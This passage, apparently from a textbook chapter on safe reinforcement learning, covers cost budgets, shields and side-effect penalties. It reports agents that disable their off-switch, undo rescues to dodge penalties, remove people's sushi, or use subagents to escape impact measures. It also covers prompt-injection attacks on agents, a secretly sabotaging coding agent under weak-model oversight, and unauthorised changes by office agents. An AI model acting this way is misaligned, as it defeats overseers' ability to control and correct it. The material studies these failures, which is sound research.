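A stricter option is to limit the cost added up so far, at every moment. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this an *anytime constraint*. With budget B, it requires

P( c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k ≤ B for every k ) = 1

The paper's example is a car with a limited fuel tank. Fuel use is the cost, refueling is a negative cost, and the tank's capacity is the budget. The car "cannot run on expected or future gas", so a low average over many trips doesn't help a driver whose tank is empty, and neither does a filling station farther down the road.

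If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, and limiting it at every moment is the same as limiting the final total of every episode. The two limits differ only when there are refunds, as there are under the signed-change rule. Without discounting, the running total of signed changes after t steps is

Φ(s_t) − Φ(s₀)

Keeping the running total at or below B caps the hazard level Φ(s_t) at Φ(s₀) + B.

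| Route | Running total after each step | Highest | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 5, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Detour | 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 |

A limit of 3 on the running total rejects the direct route and accepts the detour, whereas any limit on the final total accepts both or rejects both. A cancelling cost can therefore restrict the robot's route if the limit applies before later terms cancel earlier ones. The robot can still wait at the Landing, or go back and forth between Home and the Corridor, without using up any allowance.

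The starting place matters because the limit applies to the rise in hazard since the start. If the robot starts on the Ledge, a limit of 3 lets it go anywhere with a hazard level up to 8. A designer who wants the same cap wherever the robot starts can set B to the cap minus Φ(s₀), or cap the hazard level directly and drop the step cost.

Discounting also breaks the equivalence. The running total becomes γᵗΦ(s_t) − Φ(s₀), so the cap on Φ(s_t) loosens over time. At γ = 0.9 and a limit of 3, the robot cannot step from Home onto the Ledge immediately. If it waits at Home for four steps and then moves, its running total on the Ledge is 0.9⁵ × 5, or about 2.95, which is within the limit.

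A conversion that is harmless for final totals can cause a similar failure. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues assume that costs are never negative and point out that a designer can always add a positive amount to the costs and the limit. Suppose every episode lasts 20 steps, with the robot waiting at Goal once it arrives. Adding 4 to every signed change removes the negative costs, and raising the limit from 3 to 83 keeps the final-total limit equivalent. But on the Ledge, after one step, the running total is 9, far below 83. To preserve the running limit, the designer would have to raise it gradually, to 3 + 4t after t steps.

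### The difficulty of planning under a running limit

For penalties in general, the agent has to keep track of its running total. Suppose the limit on the total is 1, the first step adds a penalty of 0 or 1 by chance, and on the second step the agent can collect a reward that comes with a penalty of 1. It should collect the reward only if the first penalty was 0. An agent that does not know its running total must either always refuse the reward or sometimes exceed the limit.

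An agent that tracks its running total doesn't need to randomize. McMahan and Zhu prove that any randomized policy can be replaced with a deterministic one that stays within the same limit and earns at least as much reward. Under an average budget, by contrast, the robot sometimes did best by tossing a coin at Home.

Finding the best policy is still hard because the knapsack problem is a special case. In that problem, an agent accepts or refuses one item at each step to fill a bag of limited capacity, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that respects all of them is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can always find a feasible policy close to the best one unless every problem in NP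 can be solved efficiently.

McMahan and Zhu's exact method lists every combination of state and running total that the agent could reach without risking a violation. It then solves an ordinary MDP with these combinations as its states. The number of different totals can double at every step, and a knapsack problem with only 15 steps took about a minute to solve.

Their faster method rounds costs down to multiples of a small unit, so many running totals become equal. For an episode of H steps and a tolerance ε, the unit is ε/H. Each step's rounding error is at most one unit, so the policy exceeds the budget by at most ε. It also gets at least as much reward as the best policy that respects the budget. With a tolerance of 10% of the budget, problems with 100 steps took about two seconds to solve.

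If the agent must never exceed the budget, the designer can run the same method with a smaller budget, but this may reduce the reward. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, the strict and tolerant versions earned similar rewards. The method is efficient only if the largest possible cost of a single step is not enormous compared with the budget or the size of the problem.

Signed changes avoid this difficulty because the robot's starting and current places determine its running total. A planner can delete every place where the total exceeds the cap, along with every action that might lead to one. It then deletes any place left with no safe action and repeats the process until no more deletions are needed.

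### Limiting each step

Some requirements apply to each moment separately. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the examples of a self-driving car, which must avoid collisions at all times, and a robot holding a glass, which must not let go until the glass is on a stable surface. They define a *state-wise constraint* with limit w as

E[cₜ] ≤ w for every step t

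When each step has its own limit on the expected penalty, a negative penalty on one step cannot offset a positive penalty on another. The expectation still averages over episodes, so a step with a penalty of 50 in half of all episodes and 0 in the rest meets a limit of 25.

With a separate constraint for every step, the solving time also grows almost with the cube of the episode length. Zhao and colleagues therefore limit the highest cost in an episode, averaged over episodes, and add the highest cost so far to the state, as the peak rule does. No step's cost can exceed the highest in its episode, so this one limit covers every step. For each policy update, their proof requires a safety margin proportional to the episode length.

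A step limit caps the hazard itself under the level rule, but under the signed-change rule it limits only how fast the hazard can rise. With signed changes, a limit of 3 stops the robot from going from a hazard level of 0 to the Ledge's level of 5 in one step. But if a ramp led to the Ledge through places with hazard levels of 2 and 4, the robot could climb it with charges of 2, 2 and 1, all within the limit.

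A designer can also express a step limit as a limit on the total. *FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) assigns a penalty of 1 to each step that breaks the rule and 0 to every other step, and sets the budget to 0. Neither kind of offsetting is then possible, because totals that are never negative can average 0 only if virtually all of them are 0. An ordinary budget on the expected total therefore protects virtually every episode if training meets it, but an agent that averages 0.1 violations per episode still breaks the rule in some episodes.

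The reverse conversion is less natural. Sun and colleagues give the example of a video game in which a player can survive a certain number of attacks. That limit applies to the whole game, and there is no sensible way to divide it among individual moments in advance. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead sets the step limit during the episode, based on the remaining budget, the remaining time and other information about the situation. With an equal split, an agent with a budget of 10 left for five steps could use 2 on the next step. If it used none, the limit for the following step would rise to 2.5.

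### Telling the agent how much budget remains

An agent that knows its remaining budget can take more risks when it has plenty left and fewer when it does not. Tetteh and Fleming describe Sauté RL, a 2022 method that adds to the state the fraction of the budget still unspent. The fraction z starts at 1 and changes at each step by

z ← z − c/d

When z falls below zero, a penalty replaces the task reward. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) adapts this idea to language models as they generate text, without retraining them. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) rules out unsafe actions with a budget that changes at every step.

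Knowing the running total also lets a designer penalize only the episodes that exceed the limit. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent chooses among three routes with a cost limit of 4. Two of them earn 8 and cost 5, and the third earns 3 and costs 3. An ordinary penalty with weight λ applies to all three, so the safe route is best only when 3 − 3λ is greater than 8 − 5λ, which requires λ above 2.5. If the penalty applies only to routes over the limit, the safe route is best when 3 is greater than 8 − 5λ, which requires only λ above 1. As λ grows without bound, the best policy never exceeds the limit.

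When costs include refunds, the program has to check the budget at every step, not only at the end of the episode.

Strict limits of this kind also exclude policies that an average budget allows. *ProSh* gives an example in which the best policy under an average budget takes each of two actions half the time, as with the coin-tossing robot. A remaining-budget method rules out the action with the larger penalty because its total would exceed the budget. This is the intended result unless low totals in some episodes can properly offset high totals in others, in which case it is a loss.

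### Shields

A *shield* blocks actions before the agent takes them, during and after training. The simplest shield for the robot would block every move onto the Ledge, no matter how much reward lay beyond it.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a shield for tasks in which some risk is unavoidable. The designer sets the highest acceptable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and a program calculates the lowest probability the agent could achieve from each state. During the run, the agent has a risk allowance and assigns a new one to each state it might reach next. The average of the new allowances, weighted by how likely each state is, must not exceed the current allowance, and no state may get less than its lowest achievable risk.

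Suppose the allowance is 5% and a passage leads with equal probability to a safe room or to a balcony where the risk of a fall is at least 8%. The agent can assign 0% to the room and 10% to the balcony, which average 5%. If the balcony's lowest risk were 12%, the average would be at least 6%, and the shield would stop the agent from always taking the passage.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses actions based on the agent's current state and allowance stays within the original limit, even during training. Like the Lyapunov allowances of Chow and colleagues, these allowances constrain the agent's choices as it acts. However, the designer must know how likely each action is to lead to each state, at least as far as safety is concerned.

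*ProSh* removes this requirement by learning an estimate of the lowest achievable cost. When the agent's planned actions would exceed its allowance, the shield mixes in the action that appears safest. The guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is. *ProSh* limits expected cost, so by design it lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones.

### When offsetting is acceptable

Averaging over episodes suits harms that add up in the same way whenever they occur. A ton of carbon dioxide has almost the same effect on the climate whether a delivery company emits it on Monday or Tuesday, so the company can offset a heavy day with a light one. Averaging also suits the load on a machine if wear depends on total use, but not if a single overload can break the machine.

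Letting a later event offset an earlier penalty within an episode makes sense when the event restores what was used up. Recharging a battery does this, but the robot must also avoid running out before it reaches the charger. A limit on the running total accounts for both the recharge and the need to reach the charger.

Injuries are different because treatment does not undo them, and one patient's good health does not compensate another for harm. A designer should therefore not cancel the penalty for an injury after treatment or let a mild day offset a severe accident. But some risk usually remains, and any limit on its probability is a limit on an average over possible outcomes. Such a limit can hide who bears the risk. A 2% injury rate could mean 2% for everyone, or 20% for one patient in ten and none for the rest. Setting separate limits for different groups would reveal the difference.

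### Safety budgets for language-model agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAgentBench-2K*, trained a language-model agent under limits on its expected costs per episode. The agent plays a family doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and tests, and then either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. One cost covers safety failures, defined as missed or unnecessary referrals, and another covers resource use. Chen and colleagues argue that good performance later in a consultation cannot compensate for unsafe acts.

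They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, and with a constrained version of GRPO that uses multipliers. Of the 485 test cases, 201 required a referral.

| Model | Diagnoses correct | Required referrals missed | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
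| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

The constrained version did better than ordinary GRPO on all three measures, but the difference in missed referrals was only three patients. Both versions were still far from safe. Larger models also did poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 67.2% of required referrals, although it had the highest diagnostic accuracy of the 16 models in the benchmark, at 70.0%.

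The constraint also limits an average over patients, so careful handling of one patient can offset a missed referral in another, which is the kind of offsetting hardest to defend in medicine. Both kinds of error count toward the same safety cost, so fewer unnecessary referrals can also make room for more missed ones. Separate limits on the two kinds of error would prevent this. Chen and colleagues capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. If the multiplier reaches that cap, it acts as a fixed weight and may not keep the safety cost within budget.

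GRPO can also remove the multiplier's effect, because it usually rescales the rewards within each group of attempts to a standard spread. If two attempts do the task equally well but have safety costs of 0 and 1, their penalized rewards differ by λ, but rescaling turns them into +1 and −1 for any positive λ. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) identifies this problem in models that process images and text, along with bias in the program that scores safety. Correcting both reduced harmful responses on held-out tests from 8.9% under standard GRPO to 4.8%. Chen and colleagues standardize rewards and costs separately, which keeps the multiplier from cancelling in this way.

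A designer can also enforce a budget while the agent is running, without training it. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one safety budget for a whole task. Before each step, a program samples several possible results of the proposed action, scores their risk and takes a weighted average of the worst. If that average exceeds the remaining budget, the program rejects the action and the agent must propose another. After repeated failures, the program ends the task with a safe response.

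They tested the method against attacks that insert malicious instructions into the agent's input. With Llama3-70B, the attacks succeeded 87.75% of the time without a defense and 43.50% with the full method. Replacing the worst-case measure with an ordinary average raised the rate to 69.75%, and removing the shared budget raised it back to 87.75%. The agent's performance on ordinary tasks did not decline. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the method reduced successful attacks from 69.80% to 48.40%.

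## Penalizing side effects: baselines, undoing and delayed harm

Every penalty so far requires the designer to know what to penalize, such as standing on a ledge or missing a referral. But nobody can list everything a robot might damage while carrying a box across a house. A more general approach is to penalize *side effects*, meaning changes to the environment that the task does not require. The program compares the actual state with a reference state, the *baseline*, and penalizes the agent for the difference. (The average that training algorithms subtract is also called a baseline, but it is unrelated.) *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this kind of baseline is a reference for measuring an agent's impact, not a standard for judging its performance.

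### Three baselines and two measures

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the state in which the agent began.
- The *never-acted baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *last-action baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its most recent action.

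They call the second "inaction" and the third "stepwise inaction". The third comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*.

The designer must also decide how to measure the difference between two states. If sₜ is the actual state and sₜ′ the baseline, the general formula of Krakovna and colleagues is

d(sₜ; sₜ′) = Σ wₓ f( Vₓ(sₜ′) − Vₓ(sₜ) )

The sum runs over a set of possible goals x. Vₓ(s) is how well the agent could achieve goal x from state s, wₓ is the weight of that goal, and f determines which differences count. The agent's reward at each step is the task reward minus β times d, where β is a fixed weight.

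In *relative reachability*, the goals are all the states of the environment, and Vₓ(s) measures how quickly the agent could get from s to x. Its value is γᵣ raised to the number of steps needed, or 0 if x is unreachable from s. The function f is max(0, difference), so the penalty is the average loss of access to states. Breaking a vase cuts the agent off from every state in which that vase is whole, and breaking a hundred vases cuts it off from many more.

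In *attainable utility preservation*, the goals are a set of auxiliary reward functions, and Vₓ(s) is the best return the agent could get from each. The function f is the absolute value, so the agent is penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their small test worlds. They take this as evidence that many goals become easier or harder together. For example, a broken machine hinders nearly every plan for a factory.

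An older, simpler measure depends only on how easily the agent could get back to the baseline, and it gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, however small. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a world where the agent had to push a box out of its way and could not undo the push. The shorter path wedged the box in a corner, while pushing it in the other direction left it usable. With the simple measure, the agent took the shorter path whatever the baseline. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it almost always left the box usable.

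### When side-effect penalties telescope

Suppose the world is static (nothing changes unless the agent acts), there is no discounting, and f leaves the difference unchanged. The last-action baseline is then the previous state, sₜ₋₁. If V(s) is the weighted sum of all the Vₓ(s), the penalty at each step is V(sₜ₋₁) − V(sₜ). This is the signed-change rule with lost ability in place of hazard, so the total over T steps telescopes to V(s₀) − V(s_T), the ability the agent has lost by the end.

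However, relative reachability counts only losses, like the increases-only rule, and attainable utility counts changes in both directions, like the absolute-change rule, so neither of the two published measures uses plain differences. For example, suppose V starts at 10. A robot moves a chair into a doorway, lowering V to 7, and then puts it back, restoring V to 10. It then breaks a vase, lowering V to 9.

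| Penalty | Block doorway | Clear doorway | Break vase | Each later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last action, plain difference | 3 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Last action, losses only | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last action, absolute | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Never acted, losses only | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The plain differences add up to 1, which is 10 − 9. Counting only the losses gives 4, and taking absolute values gives 7. In a static world, the never-acted baseline is the same as the starting state, so the penalty in the last row works like the level rule, and the robot incurs the penalty for the vase again at every step until the episode ends.

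### Why an agent might undo its own work

The repeated penalty in the last row creates a strange incentive when the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues describe a vase on a conveyor belt that will fall off the end and break. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so a rescued vase deviates from the never-acted baseline.

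Suppose the agent gets a penalty of 1 for every step of this deviation in a 20-step episode. If it takes the vase off at step 2 and leaves it off, its total penalty is 19, for steps 2 to 20. If it puts the vase back at step 4, its total penalty is only 2, for steps 2 and 3 (ignoring the short delay before the vase breaks). It has already collected its reward for the rescue, so it scores 17 higher if it puts the vase back and lets it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

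With the last-action baseline, the agent receives one penalty, when it takes the vase off. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so a safe vase no longer counts as a deviation and the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

The starting-state baseline has a different fault. It penalizes the agent for changes that people or natural processes cause, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. To show this *interference*, Krakovna and colleagues put a dish of sushi on the belt and a hungry person at its end. When the person eats the sushi, states that contain the sushi become unreachable. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi away.

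### The vase and sushi experiments

In both tests the agent learned by Q-learning on a small grid. It explored less and less over 9,000 episodes and not at all in the last 1,000. In the vase test it received 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and in the sushi test 50 for reaching a goal square, which took the same number of steps whether or not it moved the sushi. Moving was free in both. Krakovna and colleagues scaled the results so that 1 was the best possible behavior and 0 was offsetting or interference, and averaged them over 20 runs. These are the results for relative reachability with γᵣ = 0.99:

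| Baseline | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| Starting state | good | 0 |
| Never acted | 0 | near 1 |
| Last action | good | near 1 |

For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best behavior. The zeros are convincing because none of these weights prevented them. In the vase test, the agent loses no reward by moving, so even a tiny penalty makes it worthwhile to put the vase back. The good scores are a best case, because choosing the weight this way requires measuring the agent's true performance, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a penalty for side effects.

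Offsetting also depended on the measure. With γᵣ = 1, relative reachability penalized only permanent losses, not delays. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty and the agent had no reason to put the vase back, even with the never-acted baseline. Offsetting returned when the measure counted gains as well as losses.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five tests, with agents that had a perfect model of the world and looked nine steps ahead. The agent with the attainable utility penalty and the last-action baseline passed all five. Switching to the never-acted baseline made the agent put the vase back, and using the starting state as the baseline made it block a pallet already on its way to a person.

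Penalizing only losses caused a different failure. In one test, the episode ended after two steps unless the agent disabled an off-switch. An agent that has been shut down can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch raised the agent's abilities relative to doing nothing, and a loss-only penalty did not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues also found, using the never-acted baseline, that agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any difference left it alone. They caution that penalizing every difference also hinders an agent from making improvements that people want.

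### Harm that arrives later

The last-action baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

The off-switch example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step, with the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. If the agent disables the switch at the first opportunity, this goal is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch, so the goal is worth 249. The penalty is the difference, 1, when it should be 250.

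The usual remedy is for the program to compare two forecasts, called *inaction rollouts*. One predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing more after its action, and the other predicts what would happen if it had skipped that action too. The agent then receives the penalty for breaking the vase at the moment it lets go.

But a penalty based on forecasts applies when the agent sets harm in motion, whether or not the harm ever happens. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that has to go to the shops. It opens the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so walking away adds no further penalty, and closing the door doesn't cancel the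 earlier one.

The same problem can be much more serious. Suppose a self-driving car sets off along a straight road toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Once it has accelerated, it will keep its speed unless it brakes, so the forecast includes the collision and the car is penalized at that moment. Suppose the trip is worth 30 and the penalty for the predicted collision is 20. Driving through the light leaves the car with 10. Stopping for two steps, which loses 1 per step, leaves it with 8, because braking doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. No penalty weight makes the car set off and then brake. If the designer doubles the penalty to 40, the car never sets off, although it could stop at the light and hurt nobody.

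### The missing refund

In both examples, the agent has no reason to prevent the harm because it gets no credit for doing so. Plain differences would give it that credit. Let W(s) be the value of the state that the world eventually settles into if the agent does nothing from s onward. In a deterministic world, one step of doing nothing leaves W unchanged, so the last-action penalty with plain differences is W(sₜ₋₁) − W(sₜ). This penalty telescopes even though the world is not static. The car would receive a penalty of 20 for accelerating and a credit of 20 for braking.

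The table compares the rules when each change in the forecast counts as 1. The last column applies the never-acted baseline once, at the end of the episode, and counts only losses.

| Behavior | Plain difference | Losses only | Absolute | Never acted, losses at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door, leave it open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open door, close it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Leave the sushi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
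| Take the sushi away | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rescue the vase, keep it safe | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rescue the vase, put it back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Accept being switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disable the off-switch | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

None of the four options handles every case correctly. Plain differences give the right incentive for the door and the vase, but they reward the agent for taking people's sushi and disabling its off-switch. Absolute values discourage both but penalize closing the door. The last column handles the door, the sushi and the vase correctly but does not penalize disabling the off-switch.

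The reason is that a penalty that measures only how far the world has moved from a baseline cannot distinguish wanted offsetting from unwanted offsetting. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a rule for telling them apart. Offsetting is desirable when it undoes a means to the goal, such as the open door, and undesirable when it undoes a consequence of the goal, such as the safe vase.

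### Proposed remedies

Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 that designers return to the never-acted baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door, and let the task reward prevent harmful offsetting. The agent should receive that reward in every state where the task is complete, not just once for completing it. In the 20-step vase example, suppose the agent gains r for each step that the vase is off the belt and loses w for each step of deviation. Keeping the vase safe earns 19(r − w) and putting it back after two steps earns 2(r − w), so the agent keeps it safe whenever r is greater than w. The argument for relying on the task reward is that the designer has to specify the task anyway, whereas nobody can list all the side effects.

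Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage in the states that give this reward. Many tasks have no moment of completion, because the reward comes in small amounts throughout. And an agent that earns reward for every step after finishing has a new incentive to avoid being shut down. The last objection seems the most serious, because a loss-only penalty already fails to protect the off-switch.

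If the designer cannot change the reward, the program can reset the baseline each time the agent earns a reward, using what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. After the rescue, the new baseline includes the safe vase. Between rewards, the agent still has a reason to close doors behind it. This works only when rewards are rare and mark real progress. The program also has to forecast at every reset, or the penalty will miss delayed harm from earlier actions.

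Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the result with doing nothing for the same number of steps. The agent can then undo recent effects but has no incentive to undo old ones. They argue that reversing an old change is more dangerous because people may have made decisions that rely on that change. The penalty still doesn't count harm that appears after the planned steps.

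Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, removed the repeated charge instead. Their penalty at each step is the *change* in the distance from the baseline, which Naiff and Goel write as

γd(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ; sₜ′)

The distance is zero at the start, so the sum telescopes to γᵀd(s_T; s′_T), and Griffin and colleagues prove that only the agent's final impact matters. In the undiscounted vase example, the total penalty is now 1 for keeping the vase safe and 0 for putting it back. The agent still gains by offsetting, but only 1 instead of 17, so a modest reward for a safe vase would stop it. Because a distance is never negative, the running total of penalties never falls below zero, and the agent cannot gain anything by improving on the baseline. In grid worlds, Griffin and colleagues' agents avoided side effects and could still complete their tasks. As with any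 penalty that cancels, the agent receives no net penalty for damage that it repairs before the end.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model of the task to identify which states are consequences of reaching the goal, and penalizing the agent only for undoing those. This matches their distinction exactly, but someone has to supply the causal model. They leave tasks without a clear goal state as an open problem.

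### When doing nothing is dangerous

All these methods except the starting-state baseline assume that the program can predict what would happen if it did nothing. If it is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that with the last-action baseline, the car would get no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but a designer would have to choose a suitable default for every kind of task. The never-acted baseline can fail too, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of an agent that takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

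Forecasts add another difficulty because they are based on the agent stopping after its current action. When an agent is about to jump, the forecast leaves out everything it would do in the air, so it may not include a proper landing. Lindner and colleagues propose forecasting with the agent's actual policy instead.

Chance events also complicate the comparison. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the person when they are going to knock over the vase, and it should not break the vase itself when they aren't. An average over both futures cannot separate these cases. That requires knowing whether this particular person was going to knock over the vase, which is possible in a simulator that can replay the same random numbers but not in the real world.

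The never-acted baseline also depends on how much time has passed, so the state has to include a clock or the baseline itself.

### Paying to have fewer options

An attainable utility penalty depends on what the agent *could* do, so the agent may also give up reward to limit its own later choices.

Suppose an agent has to walk to a blue button, and the one auxiliary goal is to press a red button, which is worth 0.9ⁿ from n steps away. The agent starts 7 steps from the red button, passes within 3 steps of it, and ends 7 steps away. With the last-action baseline and absolute values, the penalty for each step is the size of the change in 0.9ⁿ. Ignoring the discount on the penalties themselves, they add up to 0.9³ − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.25 as the agent approaches the red button and another 0.25 as it moves away, for a total of 0.50.

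Now suppose the agent can first lock its steering so that it cannot reach the red button for 20 steps. This lowers the value of the auxiliary goal from 0.9⁷ to 0.9²⁰, which incurs a penalty of 0.36. During the eight-step walk, the time until the agent could press the button depends only on the lock, so stepping and standing still leave it equally far from that goal, and the walk adds no penalty. When the lock opens, the agent's options return without a penalty because they would have returned anyway. Locking its steering therefore lowers the agent's total penalty by 0.14.

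The agent was never going to press the red button, so the lock changes only the hypothetical alternatives on which the penalty depends. This makes the agent inconsistent over time, because it would accept a loss now to restrict a later self that has the same task. The other baselines do not remove the problem. With the never-acted baseline, the imaginary agent stays 7 steps from the red button and the real agent is penalized for being closer, so the real agent can again gain from a lock that keeps the button out of reach.

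The agent is not inconsistent if the lock is part of the environment and the state records its setting. The penalty is then an ordinary function of the state and the action. An agent that maximizes such a reward locks the steering because that is the best plan, and it would still endorse the plan at every later moment. But it still has an incentive to lock the steering, because the reward now depends on a lock that the designer does not care about.

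The incentive is not always harmful, since a designer may want an agent to give up some power to do its job. The same gap between what the agent can do and what will happen is more worrying when a second agent is involved. Naiff and Goel summarize an argument by Stuart Armstrong that an agent penalized for gaining ability can build a *subagent*, a separate program that gains the ability instead. The first agent avoids the penalty, which measures only what that agent could do itself. A penalty for losing ability does not have this loophole. People can also serve as the subagent. A comment on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* warns that if the penalty ignores how people react to the agent, the agent has an incentive to bring about its effects through them.

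*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the attainable-utility and future-task methods protect the agent's own options. Those usually overlap with everyone else's. For example, a broken vase is useless to everyone. But an agent could harm a person without losing any options of its own.

### Later tests

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In a deterministic world, it gives the same incentives as relative reachability. In their tests on the sushi task, an agent without a baseline took the sushi away in every episode, while an agent with the never-acted baseline never did. When a neural network estimated the future rewards, the two agents took the sushi away at rates of 0.64 and 0.05 per episode, respectively.

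In a puzzle where the agent collected two coins and could wedge two boxes against walls, an ordinary agent wedged both boxes. So did an agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state, because collecting the coins had already made that impossible. The exact future-task method wedged neither, and the neural network version wedged 0.53 boxes on average. With three coins and three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the neural network version averaged 1.04 wedged boxes, compared with 3 for the ordinary agent. These results support the choice of measure and the need for a baseline. They provide little evidence about the door argument, since none of the tasks required the agent to undo something it had set in motion.

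Simple penalties have often hurt performance. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a benchmark in which agents build or remove patterns on a grid, a penalty for side effects almost always reduced performance. On one task, even a mild penalty almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit, without making it any safer. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which extended attainable utility to larger worlds, warns that the method may lower performance on the main task and that competition could tempt developers to cut corners on safety.

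The last-action baseline remains in use despite the problems shown by the door and red light examples. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the original reasons, which are that it does not penalize the agent repeatedly for the same action or penalize it for not acting. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar structure. At each step, the penalty is β times the rate at which the agent's action would cause harm relative to a reference action, such as a less invasive treatment in place of surgery.

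Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, carry the idea over to language-model agents. They see three limits in attainable utility: somebody has to compute the best return for every auxiliary goal, nothing says how large the weight should be, and the method guarantees no particular rate of violations. In their version, weaker models act as overseers and score each proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious baseline action. The weight λ then changes after every step:

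λ ← λ + η(loss − α)

where α is the acceptable rate of violations. It works like the multiplier in a constrained problem, except that it adjusts while the agent is in use.

The experiment used 300 real software problems. In about half of them, the coding agent had been secretly told to put a security flaw into its most thorough solution. The baseline was a minimal solution without a flaw.

| Method | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved |
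|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at the 5% target it failed to solve most of the extra problems that the unsupervised agent solved. It also reduced ethical violations in text-based games, with less effect on the reward.

The guarantee requires that the baseline action never cause a violation. That is a reasonable assumption for a minimal software patch, but it fails for the car approaching the red light, where the default action is the dangerous one. The penalty also uses absolute differences, so an action that overseers consider much better than the baseline is penalized as heavily as one they consider much worse. An agent would therefore be penalized for stopping something harmful that it had begun several steps earlier.

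Side effects are still common in current agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and counted changes that the user had not authorized. These occurred in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Ambiguous instructions made them more likely, but they also occurred in 8.4% of runs on unambiguous tasks that contained a hidden trap. The benchmark compares the agent's changes with what the user permitted, rather than with a world in which the agent did nothing. This avoids most of the difficulties with baselines, because permission to go to the shops can include opening the door and require closing it. However, someone has to write down the permissions for every task.
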